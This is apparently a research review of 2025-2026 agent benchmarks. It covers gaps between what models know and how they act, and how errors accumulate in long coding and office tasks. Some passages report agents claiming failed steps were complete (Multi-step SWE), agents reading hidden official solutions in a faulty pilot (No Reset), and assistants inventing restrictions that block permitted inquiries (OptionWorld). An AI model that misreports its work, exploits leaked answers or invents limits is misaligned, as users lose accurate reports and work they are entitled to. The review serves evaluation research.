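An agent that loses money in a changing market may have misread the situation, or it may have read it correctly and responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a simulation to separate the losses caused by these two errors. The agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions affect its costs, including port congestion, a supplier's health and the level of demand. The agent sees only imperfect signs of these conditions, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Each week, it places an order and writes down what it believes is happening.

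Two automatic policies provide a scale. The simpler one restocks to a fixed level every week and ignores all the signs. The reference policy receives the same weekly information as the agent, calculates how likely each hidden condition is, and compares possible orders in about 200 simulated futures. The agent's skill score is

(C_simple − C_agent) / (C_simple − C_reference),

where C is the total cost. In one run, the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 of a possible $2,169, a score of 0.26. A negative score means that the agent would have done better to ignore the signs.

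| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill score | Stock ran out in weeks with a correctly named problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

The models named nearly the same share of the problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs were very different. The table's last column shows what Deb and Krishnan call the knowing-doing rate, and they warn against ranking models by it. The rate partly measures how severe the problems were, because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand. In weeks when a model failed to name the problem, stock ran out less often, in 11% to 19% of cases.

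An agent can also keep its shelves full by overspending. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure, but it locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra goods and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on their way, although it sold only about 20 a week. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake during port congestion. It had no stock left but decided not to order because 104 units were in transit, even though they were held up by the congestion it had diagnosed.

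Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on beliefs, not at forming them. That conclusion depends on what counts as a belief, because a good order requires estimating how long the congestion will last as well as knowing that it exists. The reference policy has the exact probabilities, while the models received only a general description, so some of their shortfall may come from missing knowledge. The detection rate also doesn't penalize false alarms, so an agent that named all six problems every week would score 100%.

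The differences between the models are better evidence, because all four had the same description. GPT-5.4 had lower costs than the simple policy in 42 of 50 runs, while Grok 4.5 did in only 21. Naming a problem was evidently not enough to produce a good response. A more direct test would be to tell the agent the true state of the port, the canal and the other hidden conditions each week and measure how much its orders improved.

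### Knowing when a tool is needed

Agents also have to decide when to use a tool. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked models which tools a task required, and separately observed which ones they used when doing it. Some tasks needed an outside source, such as a live weather service, while others, such as translating a text, needed none.

Li and colleagues measured how often a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and how often it judged wrongly but acted correctly. They call the first rate minus the second the directional gap. On tasks that needed tools, the standard version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly in 43.87% of cases and did the reverse in 1.29%, a gap of +42.58 points. For the version that thinks before it answers, the figures were 4.31% and 2.35%, a gap of +1.96 points. The researchers conclude that thinking helps a model turn a correct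 judgement into the right action.

Other results in the same experiment are less encouraging. DeepSeek-R1, which also thinks before it answers, had a gap of +44.51 on these tasks. On tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap grew from +8.55 to +33.67 when it could think. It recognised more often that it needed no tool, but in 42% of these tasks it did so and used one anyway. The model still completed 96% of the tasks successfully, but the unnecessary tool use wasted time and money.

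The standard version of Qwen3-235B may have lacked the knowledge it supposedly failed to use. It chose the right tools for 97% of the tasks that needed them, but correctly identified only 8% of the tasks that needed none. It seems to have selected tools almost regardless of whether a task needed them. A directional gap of zero doesn't guarantee good judgement either. GPT-4o had a gap of exactly zero on tasks that needed tools for only some steps, because its two kinds of mismatch were equally common, but both its judgement and its action were wrong in 89% of those tasks.

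### Definitions without understanding

The same contrast occurs with abstract concepts. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to decide whether given examples fitted the concept, produce its own example, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when completing a poem in that scheme, it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it said they do not.

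The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and about as often when asked to edit one. They misjudged between 24% and 33% of the examples they were given, while random guessing would have misjudged half. All seven models date from early 2025 or before.

Mancoridis and colleagues draw a conclusion about benchmarks from these results. They argue that an exam can test a person's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few examples will expose it.

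Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible use of the concept as valid or invalid. They call a set of questions a keystone if no mistaken human interpretation agrees with the correct one on all of them. A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. The same is true of a model if models can only misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do. A model that passes the keystone and then misuses the concept must have a kind of misunderstanding that people don't have, which they call a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They infer that exams designed for people are not valid tests of understanding in models.

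This only follows if a correct definition shows that a person understands the concept, and many students can recite definitions they can't apply. The researchers argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than scores from human participants. Some of the tasks were also fairly difficult. In one set, the model had to judge whether Reddit posts displayed a particular psychological bias, and the researchers needed behavioural scientists to supply the answers.

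A further analysis required a model to classify up to four examples correctly as well as define the concept. The share of concepts that the models then "understood" rose from 0.19 to 0.40. To qualify, a model had to answer ten more questions correctly, and a model that gets each question right 85% of the time will get all ten right only 20% of the time. Much of the apparent lack of understanding could therefore be an ordinary error rate measured against a very strict standard.

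The inference also treats exams as if they tested only definitions. A mathematics exam, for example, also asks for solutions to problems, so it does test use. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score on a set of questions still predicts scores on similar questions. Their experiment is a good reason not to treat a correct definition as proof that a model can use a concept, but a test that resembles the intended use may still be informative.

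The same study also tested whether models agreed with themselves, by asking each one to produce an example of a concept and then, in a new prompt, to judge that example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini in only 1%, so this inconsistency is evidently not inherent to language models.

### Noticing what the problem is

In professional work, the hard part may be recognising what kind of problem one has been given. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) collects 223 tasks, most based on real incidents, in which the obvious approach is often wrong. In one, a manager wants an improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has driven colleagues away. According to the files, he once sued an employer for wrongful dismissal, and he is the only person who understands three essential systems. An experienced manager would see that the plan may become evidence in court and must require him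 to document the systems. Every leading model tested wrote a conventional plan, in which some goals were subjective and others depended on his colleagues' cooperation.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 16 models, passing 27.9% of the tasks. To pass, an answer must meet all five core criteria, so a model that met each one 78% of the time would pass only about 29% of the tasks. A failed task therefore doesn't prove that the model missed the main point. Still, when models failed, their work was often thorough and well organised, and it met roughly half of the additional criteria for depth and quality. A user reading such a document would struggle to tell that it addressed the wrong problem.

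Maloo says the same models can explain the relevant ideas when asked directly, such as how a negotiating deadline reveals a buyer's intentions. But the benchmark has no version of the tasks that names the hidden problem, so there is nothing to compare the 27.9% with. A version of the engineer's case that mentioned the risk of a lawsuit would help show how much of the failure comes from not noticing the risk and how much from not knowing how to plan for it.

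### Early results on social reasoning and privacy

Two benchmarks from 2024 compared explicit and implicit uses of the same knowledge. *SimpleToM*, by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, contains short stories in which a character lacks important information. In one, a shopper picks up a closed tube of crisps without knowing they are mouldy. GPT-4o could nearly always tell whether the character knew about the problem, but it correctly predicted what the character would do next only 49.5% of the time. It correctly judged whether the character's behaviour was reasonable only 15.3% of the time, tending to judge characters unreasonable for not acting on facts they did not have.

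Gu and colleagues then reminded the model of its own answer about what the character knew and guided it to reason from that answer. Accuracy rose to 93.5% for predictions and 94.7% for judgements, so the model could evidently use the information once reminded of it. However, the reminder singled out the one fact in the story that mattered.

*PrivacyLens*, by Shao, Li and colleagues, compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their behaviour as agents, for example when writing a message for a user after reading private correspondence. Models were much better at recognising that information was too sensitive to share than at leaving it out of the message. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when their instructions included a general reminder to protect privacy.

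### Is the question a cue?

A direct question contains information. Asking whether a program is vulnerable suggests that it may be, and asking whether a shopper knows about the mould points to the fact that everything else depends on. The direct question may therefore be an easier test than the task. Or the model may have all the knowledge it needs, but nothing in the task prompts it to use that knowledge.

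General reminders help distinguish these explanations because they tell the model to look without telling it what to look for. If the model only needs a trigger to use what it knows, a general reminder should close most of the gap between what it knows when asked and what it does. If the direct question also supplies part of the answer, a general reminder should help much less than a specific one.

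*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models can fail because nothing prompts them to use an ability they have. The study put faults into the descriptions of programming problems by deleting information or adding misleading hints. All 15 models reported the faults more often when told to check for errors. GPT-4.1 reported 23% of them without this instruction and 81% with it, and o4-mini's rate rose from 12% to 71%. But the study did not test the instruction on sound descriptions, so the models may also have reported more faults that did not exist.

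General reminders helped less in the experiments with code. They closed only a small part of the gap in the tests by Patel and colleagues and almost none of it in those by Blain and Noiseux. They helped more in the tests by Patir and colleagues, where mentioning security in the prompt raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's rate of working, secure functions from 60.5% to 72.3%.

The difference may depend on how much the model still has to search once it knows that it should look. A short problem description has few places where information could be missing, so a model told to check needs little more help to find the gap. A defect that appears only months later, in combination with someone else's software, could be almost anywhere, so describing it saves the agent a long search. The agent's success at repairing such a defect is therefore poor evidence that it could have found the problem. Both explanations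 are probably right, for different tasks.

An experiment could separate them by including cases with and without a problem and testing each case with no reminder, with a general reminder, and with a description of the suspected problem. The cases without a problem would show how many of the extra reports were false alarms. None of the experiments described here includes all of these conditions.

For a person who relies on an agent at work, the unprompted result is the one that matters, whatever explains it. If the agent only needs a trigger, a standing instruction or an automatic review after each task can provide one. But this also causes some false alarms and some damage to work that was already correct, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

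If the cue has to name the problem, a standing instruction will not be enough, and the person giving the cue must already have spotted the problem, which is the hard part. A manager who has not realised that the engineer's plan may end up in court cannot tell the model so, and will get a polished plan with no sign that anything is missing. Checklists can supply specific cues for recurring problems, such as unchecked requests for memory, but they probably would not have covered the Pytest defect, which depended on a file that conda happened not to create.

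## Software studies that compare fresh starts with continuous work

An agent that fixes one bug badly has to fix the next one in a program that is still faulty. If it fails again, that may be weak evidence of how well it can fix the second bug.

Software suits the study of this problem because version-control systems let researchers restore any recorded state of a program exactly. An agent can start a task from the code that human developers had at that stage of the project, with all the earlier work done correctly, and then try the same task on code it has changed itself. Many changes also come with automatic tests, which let researchers score both attempts in the same way.

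### Chains of related bugs

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long. The bugs in a chain come from one project, in date order, and their official fixes change some of the same files, functions or classes. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked through the chains in three modes. The table shows averages over the models and three ways of managing their context.

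| Code at the start of each bug | Conversation | Bugs fixed | Whole chains fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official fixes for all earlier bugs | New for each bug | 58.9% | 20.0% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes | New for each bug | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes | Carried over | 36.9% | 16.7% |

The first two modes use the same agent, bug reports and tests, and both start with an empty conversation, so the difference between them measures the effect of the inherited code. Accuracy per bug fell in all 21 combinations of model and context method.

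The third mode also gives the agent the record of its earlier work. This made almost no difference on average, although GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. The harm seems to come from the files, unlike self-conditioning, which comes from mistakes in the model's context.

Results by position in the chain support this reading. The next table averages the seven models over the 97 chains with three bugs.

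| Position in the chain | Fixed, starting from official code | Fixed, starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| First bug | 55% | 56% |
| Second bug | 63% | 35% |
| Third bug | 65% | 22% |

Both modes start the first bug from the same code, and their results on it are nearly equal. The later bugs were slightly easier than the first when agents started from official code, so harder bugs cannot explain the decline. Peng and colleagues point out that this comparison keeps each bug's place in the sequence and repairs only the earlier work. However, the repair includes the official tests for the earlier bugs, which may give an agent more information about how the program should behave.

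### Changing too much and changing too little

One way an earlier fix can spoil a later one is by changing unrelated files. In Amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing digital circuits, the official fix for one bug changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug involved two of those three files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

The opposite happened in MONAI, a library for medical imaging. The official fix changed five files, while the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. The agent later made the right change for another bug, but a test failed because the program still lacked the changes to the other three files.

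In the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, models changed too little about nine times as often as they changed too much. In one extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a script that reproduced a bug but didn't change the faulty file.

The MONAI agent's mistake is more debatable. The bug report didn't mention the three supporting changes, and Jin and colleagues accept that some later tests depend on requirements that no agent could have inferred from the earlier reports. A developer who had fixed the first bug differently would adapt the next fix to match, but the benchmark's tests are written for the official solution.

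### Why whole chains suffered so little

The share of chains that agents fixed completely fell from 20.0% to 17.0%. In the first mode, an agent gets credit for a chain if it fixes every bug separately, starting each time from correct code, so the 20.0% can serve as a product baseline. The horizon residual is small, at ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16.

The results for whole chains and single bugs differ so much because most of the loss occurred in chains where the agent had already failed a bug. Starting from official code, agents fixed the third bug in 65% of chains and all three bugs in 20%, so in about 45% of chains they fixed the third bug after failing an earlier one. Starting from their own code, they did so in only about 5%, although agents that had fixed every earlier bug did almost as well as the baseline predicts.

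The scoring probably accounts for part of this. A bug counts as fixed only if the code passes a list of tests, including some that already passed before the official fix. Some of these may check an earlier bug that the agent never fixed, so they will fail however well it handles the new one. This seems to have happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which left the faulty file untouched for one bug and then failed several such tests on the next. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem in their running-sum experiment.

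Jin and colleagues also retested failures from a clean state. In the setting that kept the full transcript of each attempt, agents failed to fix 663 second and third bugs when working from their own code, but fixed 318 of these when retested from the official code. Inherited errors may not have caused all 318 failures, because an agent that failed by chance could succeed on a second attempt from any starting point.

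The size of the drop is also uncertain because an appendix conflicts with the main results. The appendix splits the results by the dataset each bug came from, and the drop from official to inherited code is between 2 and 10 points in every group. These groups cannot average to the overall drop of 22 points, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Some configurations did better on their own code than on official code. With summarised histories, GPT-5.5 completed 25 chains instead of 23, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 20 instead of 19. Jin and colleagues suggest that a correct earlier fix leaves something behind that helps with the next bug. This is plausible because an agent may find its own code easier to extend, but differences of one or two chains in a hundred could easily be chance.

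### Taking over work that looks finished

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided counting a mistake twice by giving agents only one task. An agent started either from clean code or from code left by another agent, which had declared the same task complete although hidden tests still failed. The request and the tests were the same in both cases, and an agent that inherited code was told nothing about the first attempt.

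In one set of tasks, made up of feature requests for open-source projects, the typical inherited program already passed 98.4% of its tests. Even so, five recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, had success rates 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they started from inherited programs than when they started from clean code. The order of the models also changed, so a ranking based on clean starts would have misled anyone choosing a model to take over such work.

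In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the same agents passed most of these tests when they began from clean code. One agent looked through the inherited changes, ran the available tests and submitted the work without editing a file. When it started from clean code, it passed all 11 tests that this submission failed. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that agents judge what remains to be done from the existing work instead of checking that work against the request.

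This is strong evidence that the starting state alone can keep an agent from showing a skill it has. But the researchers kept only work that looked complete and was not, so the evidence applies only to bad handovers. The agents also inherited code from other models and might treat their own code differently.

### Milestones in a growing program

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied longer stretches of development. They divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality, and recorded which milestones depended on others. Models scored over 80% when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from the official code. When they built each milestone on their own earlier work, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

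It is tempting to subtract and conclude that continuous work cost the agents more than 40 points of ability. The scores do not allow this, because they are not success rates. Each one combines recall R, the share of tests for new features that now pass, with precision P, which falls when the agent breaks old features:

P = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1), and Score = 2PR / (P + R).

An average milestone has about 17 tests for new features and more than 6,200 for old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests and breaks nothing scores 100%. If it also breaks 100 of the old tests, fewer than 2% of them, its precision drops to 15% and its score to 26%. If the same fault keeps those tests failing, it can lower the scores of later milestones too.

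Dependence between milestones would also lower the results, even if no single milestone were harder, because a milestone that relies on three earlier ones works only if the agent gets all four right. Peng and colleagues therefore say that the separate scores must be combined along the chain of dependencies before they are compared with continuous work.

The two kinds of test still measure very different things. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in continuous work. Deng and colleagues also found that agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate while damage to old features accumulated. They followed individual tests through the projects of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that faults inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the failures.

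*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, which may come entirely from accumulated errors. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of single rounds that began from correct code, but scored 54.0% when it worked through whole tasks. In the continuous version, a failed round ends the attempt, and a round counts as passed if any of four attempts passes it.

A task of about average length has nine rounds. With a 76.7% pass rate in each round, accumulation alone would give a score of 69% if every attempt succeeded or failed by chance. If the agent always failed the same rounds, repeated attempts would not help and the score would be 33%. The observed score of 54.0% lies between the two, so it does not show that continuous work made any round harder.

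### Separate tasks in one session

Agents may also carry material from earlier tasks into unrelated ones. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in a single session. Before each programming task, they restored the correct code but kept the agent's conversation and personal files. ChainSWE's second mode does nearly the opposite, keeping the agent's code and clearing its conversation. A second set of tasks in *No Reset* used a simulated phone with email, contacts and a calendar.

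DeepSeek v4 Pro's average success rate was 5.9 percentage points lower in long sessions than in fresh ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 1.7 and 0.3 points of their fresh-session rates, so a long session does not necessarily make an agent less capable.

However, the agents became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average on the programming tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. This may be because each run of a session builds up its own history, so the same task comes up in a different context every time.

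All three models also wrote between 20% and 60% less text per task, inspected fewer files and began editing sooner. This saved effort when they reused sound knowledge of a project, but they also reused old mistakes. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped after 130. The script stayed in its files, and the agent used it again in later tasks without checking whether any list was longer.

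Across the three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs that used scripts that checked whether they had every record. The tasks were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of script, so other differences may explain some of this gap.

Raising the context limit on the programming tasks from 200,000 tokens to a million did not help. With the larger limit, Froger and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below its fresh-session result and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 below its own. Training on tasks that followed a long history did reduce the loss in a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B. The model lost 20.2 points on programming tasks in long sessions before this training and 6.0 after reinforcement learning on sequences of such tasks, although none of the training tasks involved programming. Most of this gain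 came from practising with a long history, since training on single tasks after such a history cut the loss to 6.3. Ordinary reinforcement learning on separate tasks left the loss at 21.9.

A persistent session can also inflate a score. In a pilot run with a faulty set-up, agents in persistent sessions discovered that they could read the official solutions in a project's hidden history, and by the third task they were solving everything. Agents that started afresh for each task never discovered this.

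### Code quality and very long projects

Code that passes its tests can still be hard to build on, and maintainers may reject a patch for that reason. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how the quality of agents' code changed as the agents extended their own programs. In one problem, agents build a tool that searches Python files, then extend it to JavaScript and C++, and later to three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the program at the start will have a lot to rewrite.

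The researchers defined structural erosion as the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. It rose in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written open-source Python projects, which deteriorated less often. Instructions to write clean code improved the first version but did not slow the decline.

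GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no agent completed any of the 36 programs. But Orlanski and colleagues did not test agents on the later stages from a clean program, so the untidy code may not have caused the failures; the later stages may have been harder. A researcher could check this by giving an agent a well-organised version of the same program and asking for the same extension.

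*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It tested agents on 20 projects, such as building a C compiler in Rust, that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. In 1,300 runs, no combination of model and harness succeeded more than 30% of the time. Some agents kept repeating themselves, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Runs with long repetitions mostly failed, but the repetition may not have caused the failures, since an agent may repeat itself because it is already stuck.

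These results describe mid-2026 models well enough to help someone decide whether to give them a whole project. They do not show how the agents would have done on each part alone, so readers cannot distinguish a loss of skill from the ordinary accumulation of errors.

Newer models still have trouble with continuous work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses 69 projects of 5 to 15 steps. Each step is a substantial request with a time limit of two to four hours. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of the projects. Across nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

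That contrast resembles the pattern in ChainSWE, but it probably overstates the harm from inherited errors, because hard projects produce failures at every step and most steps retest earlier features. Zeng and colleagues leave to future work the matched test, in which each step starts from a correct solution to the earlier ones.

The agents rarely ran out of time. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Even Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong in 26% of its reports that a step was complete with no problems. A user who relies on a wrong report to begin the next step will be building on an unnoticed fault.

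## Simulated workdays and trials with human users

Outside software, it is hard to restart a job from a correct intermediate state, because work such as a day in an office has no official solution for each step. Benchmarks of such work therefore mostly report how often agents finish the whole job.

### Everyday tasks in messy folders

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical request has 43 words and comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar exports, some of them outdated or contradictory. Software tests grade ten tasks. For the other 90, a judge model checks the result against 5 to 13 criteria, and the agent passes only if the result meets them all.

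The researchers ran 19 models in up to five harnesses, for 84,600 attempts in total. GPT-6 Astra had the best average pass rate, at 62.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9%. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 66.4%. An agent can have a pass rate in this range even if it is highly accurate on each criterion. If it met each of eight independent criteria 94% of the time, it would meet all eight, and so pass, on only 61% of tasks.

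In one task, the agent must recommend a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. An old listing shows one venue as open, but an email confirms that it has a private event that evening. The agent must also name the files that established the budget and the timing. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but met all nine criteria in only 220. In another 518, it failed only because it did not name the required files.

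Naming a file seems much easier than reconciling conflicting records, so these agents may have had the skill but not used it. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that omissions accounted for 51% of failures in an earlier round of ShellBench, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the relevant information. For the restaurant task, however, Koc and colleagues caution that their counts cannot show which records an agent read or why it left one out.

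Repeated attempts provide some evidence about the cause. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%, compared with the 95% and 24% expected if every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success. It failed all three attempts in about a quarter of cases and passed only one or two in another quarter. In that second group, it could evidently do the job, but not reliably.

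Some of this inconsistency may come from the judge. When people checked a sample of its decisions, they confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Under strict grading, a judge that wrongly failed 2% of satisfied criteria would fail a perfect answer to a task with eight criteria about 15% of the time.

Scores also depended on the effort setting and the harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest effort setting and 48.9% at its highest. Its training was the same at both settings, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failures that extra effort removed. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code. A low score in one harness may therefore underestimate what a model can do in another.

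### A full day at the office

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on a longer job, a nine-hour workday at each of 56 simulated companies. Each company has nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent handles routine requests while advancing a project that depends on colleagues in other departments. It must also follow a company handbook, which has 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). A day counts as a success only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited.

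Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4%. Of the 18 models, 13 stayed below 20%. Modest differences in reliability could produce this wide spread. Suppose a day contains 20 independent duties. An agent that completes each duty 98% of the time will get through 67% of days without a failure, and one that completes each duty 92% of the time will get through 19%.

Ordinary error accumulation could therefore produce scores like these even if no duty became harder during the day. Checking this would require a product baseline, the success rates for each duty on its own multiplied together, which can't be calculated from success rates for whole days.

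Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty across benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 completed a larger share of ORGWorld's nine-hour days than of ShellBench's short requests. But the benchmarks differ in their rules and tasks, so these scores do not show that a workday is easier than a short request such as choosing a restaurant.

ORGWorld also simplifies the colleagues. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, notes that ORGWorld's simulated people follow authored scripts. Scripts make the days repeatable, but a real colleague may misunderstand a question or offer a fact nobody asked for.

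*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested whether the difficulty lies in getting information from colleagues. In 101 programming assignments, agents started with a brief handoff and had to collect the requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received all the requirements at the start, their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but their rate of completed assignments did not change.

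Collecting the requirements had therefore reduced these models' success, but they did not finish more assignments when that step was removed. Claude Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents often failed to follow up when a colleague put off answering.

Agents can also obtain the right information and then act against it. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) gave agents routine office work governed by procedures of 20 to 124 pages. Some agents carried out a required check and then ignored its result. The best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of attempts in July 2026.

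### Where long-term assistants go wrong

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) traced failures in more detail. It simulated eight people's affairs for 60 days each, and each simulation contained 24 problems that the assistant had to discover by itself. In one problem, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although an earlier bank receipt shows the payment. The assistant must connect the two records, consult the people involved and act before a deadline.

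The table shows how many problems each model handled up to a given stage, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Opened a relevant source | Identified the problem in time, with evidence | Took a valid action | Resolved the problem or kept the user's options open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.1% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.5% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.9% | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
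| Qwen3.8 Max | 81.4% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.8% | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most often before it had identified the problem. Grok 4.6 identified slightly more problems but acted on far fewer. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro identified problems equally often, but GPT-6 Astra resolved more of them. It ran in a different harness from the other five models, which may explain part of the difference.

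In 49.5% of all failures, the assistant had obtained the main facts before the deadline, but they were sometimes no longer in its context when it had to act. In the runs for which Zhang and colleagues kept the inputs, the facts were in the model's last input before the deadline in 35.5% of failures.

They also assigned a main cause to each of 1,936 failures.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
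| The assistant did not obtain, combine or retain the necessary facts | 30.2% |
| It did not take an available action, or did not adapt one that had failed | 21.3% |
| It imposed a restriction that the task did not contain | 18.9% |
| It kept a wrong or outdated record of the situation | 6.4% |
| It made an error in carrying out an action | 2.0% |
| The evidence was insufficient to identify a cause | 21.3% |

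Short tests of tool use mainly detect errors in carrying out an action, which caused very few of these failures. Invented restrictions were far more common. In one case, a Qwen assistant submitted a request for a rent review on day 19 and received a rejection. It guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to try again when that record arrived. On day 24, it was still waiting for the record, although the rejection did not require one.

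To test whether notes like this cause failures, the researchers gave a Qwen model a false note that banned contact about a problem. The model made the permitted inquiry in only 5 of 60 attempts. With a corrected note that distinguished asking a question from making a commitment, it made the inquiry in all 60. It also respected every genuine ban. The false note had therefore stopped the model from making an inquiry it was able to make. Because the researchers wrote the note, the experiment does not measure how often models mislead themselves this way.

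Other tests resumed failed runs from a saved point. At two points where Gemini had failed to compare the right records, it failed in all three further attempts without help and succeeded in all three when it received the missing facts. Reminders helped less. In one case, a reminder to follow up got the assistant working again, but it finished five days after the deadline.

These follow-up tests cover only a few cases. For most failures, OptionWorld shows where the work stopped, but not whether the model could have done that step alone. An assistant that never connects the bank receipt with the unpaid premium might also miss the connection if both records were in a short prompt. ShellBench and ORGWorld leave the same question open because, unlike the matched software comparisons, they do not pair their tasks with a separate test of each skill.

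### Rapid growth in task length

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. In METR's tests, the 50% horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an agent completes half the time, was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

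A 27-hour horizon is compatible with failure on 30% of nine-hour workdays. If a model's failure rate is constant, a 27-hour horizon implies 79% success on nine-hour tasks. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6, which fits most agents better, implies 70%. That almost matches Claude Fable 5.2's score on ORGWorld, but the match is probably a coincidence, because nine simulated hours may not equal nine hours of human work and METR's long tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers.

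Long horizons are also difficult to measure. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks would take a human. The November update added longer tasks and some that require judgement.

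Models did worse on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR staff considered none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found improvement on hard-to-score tasks.

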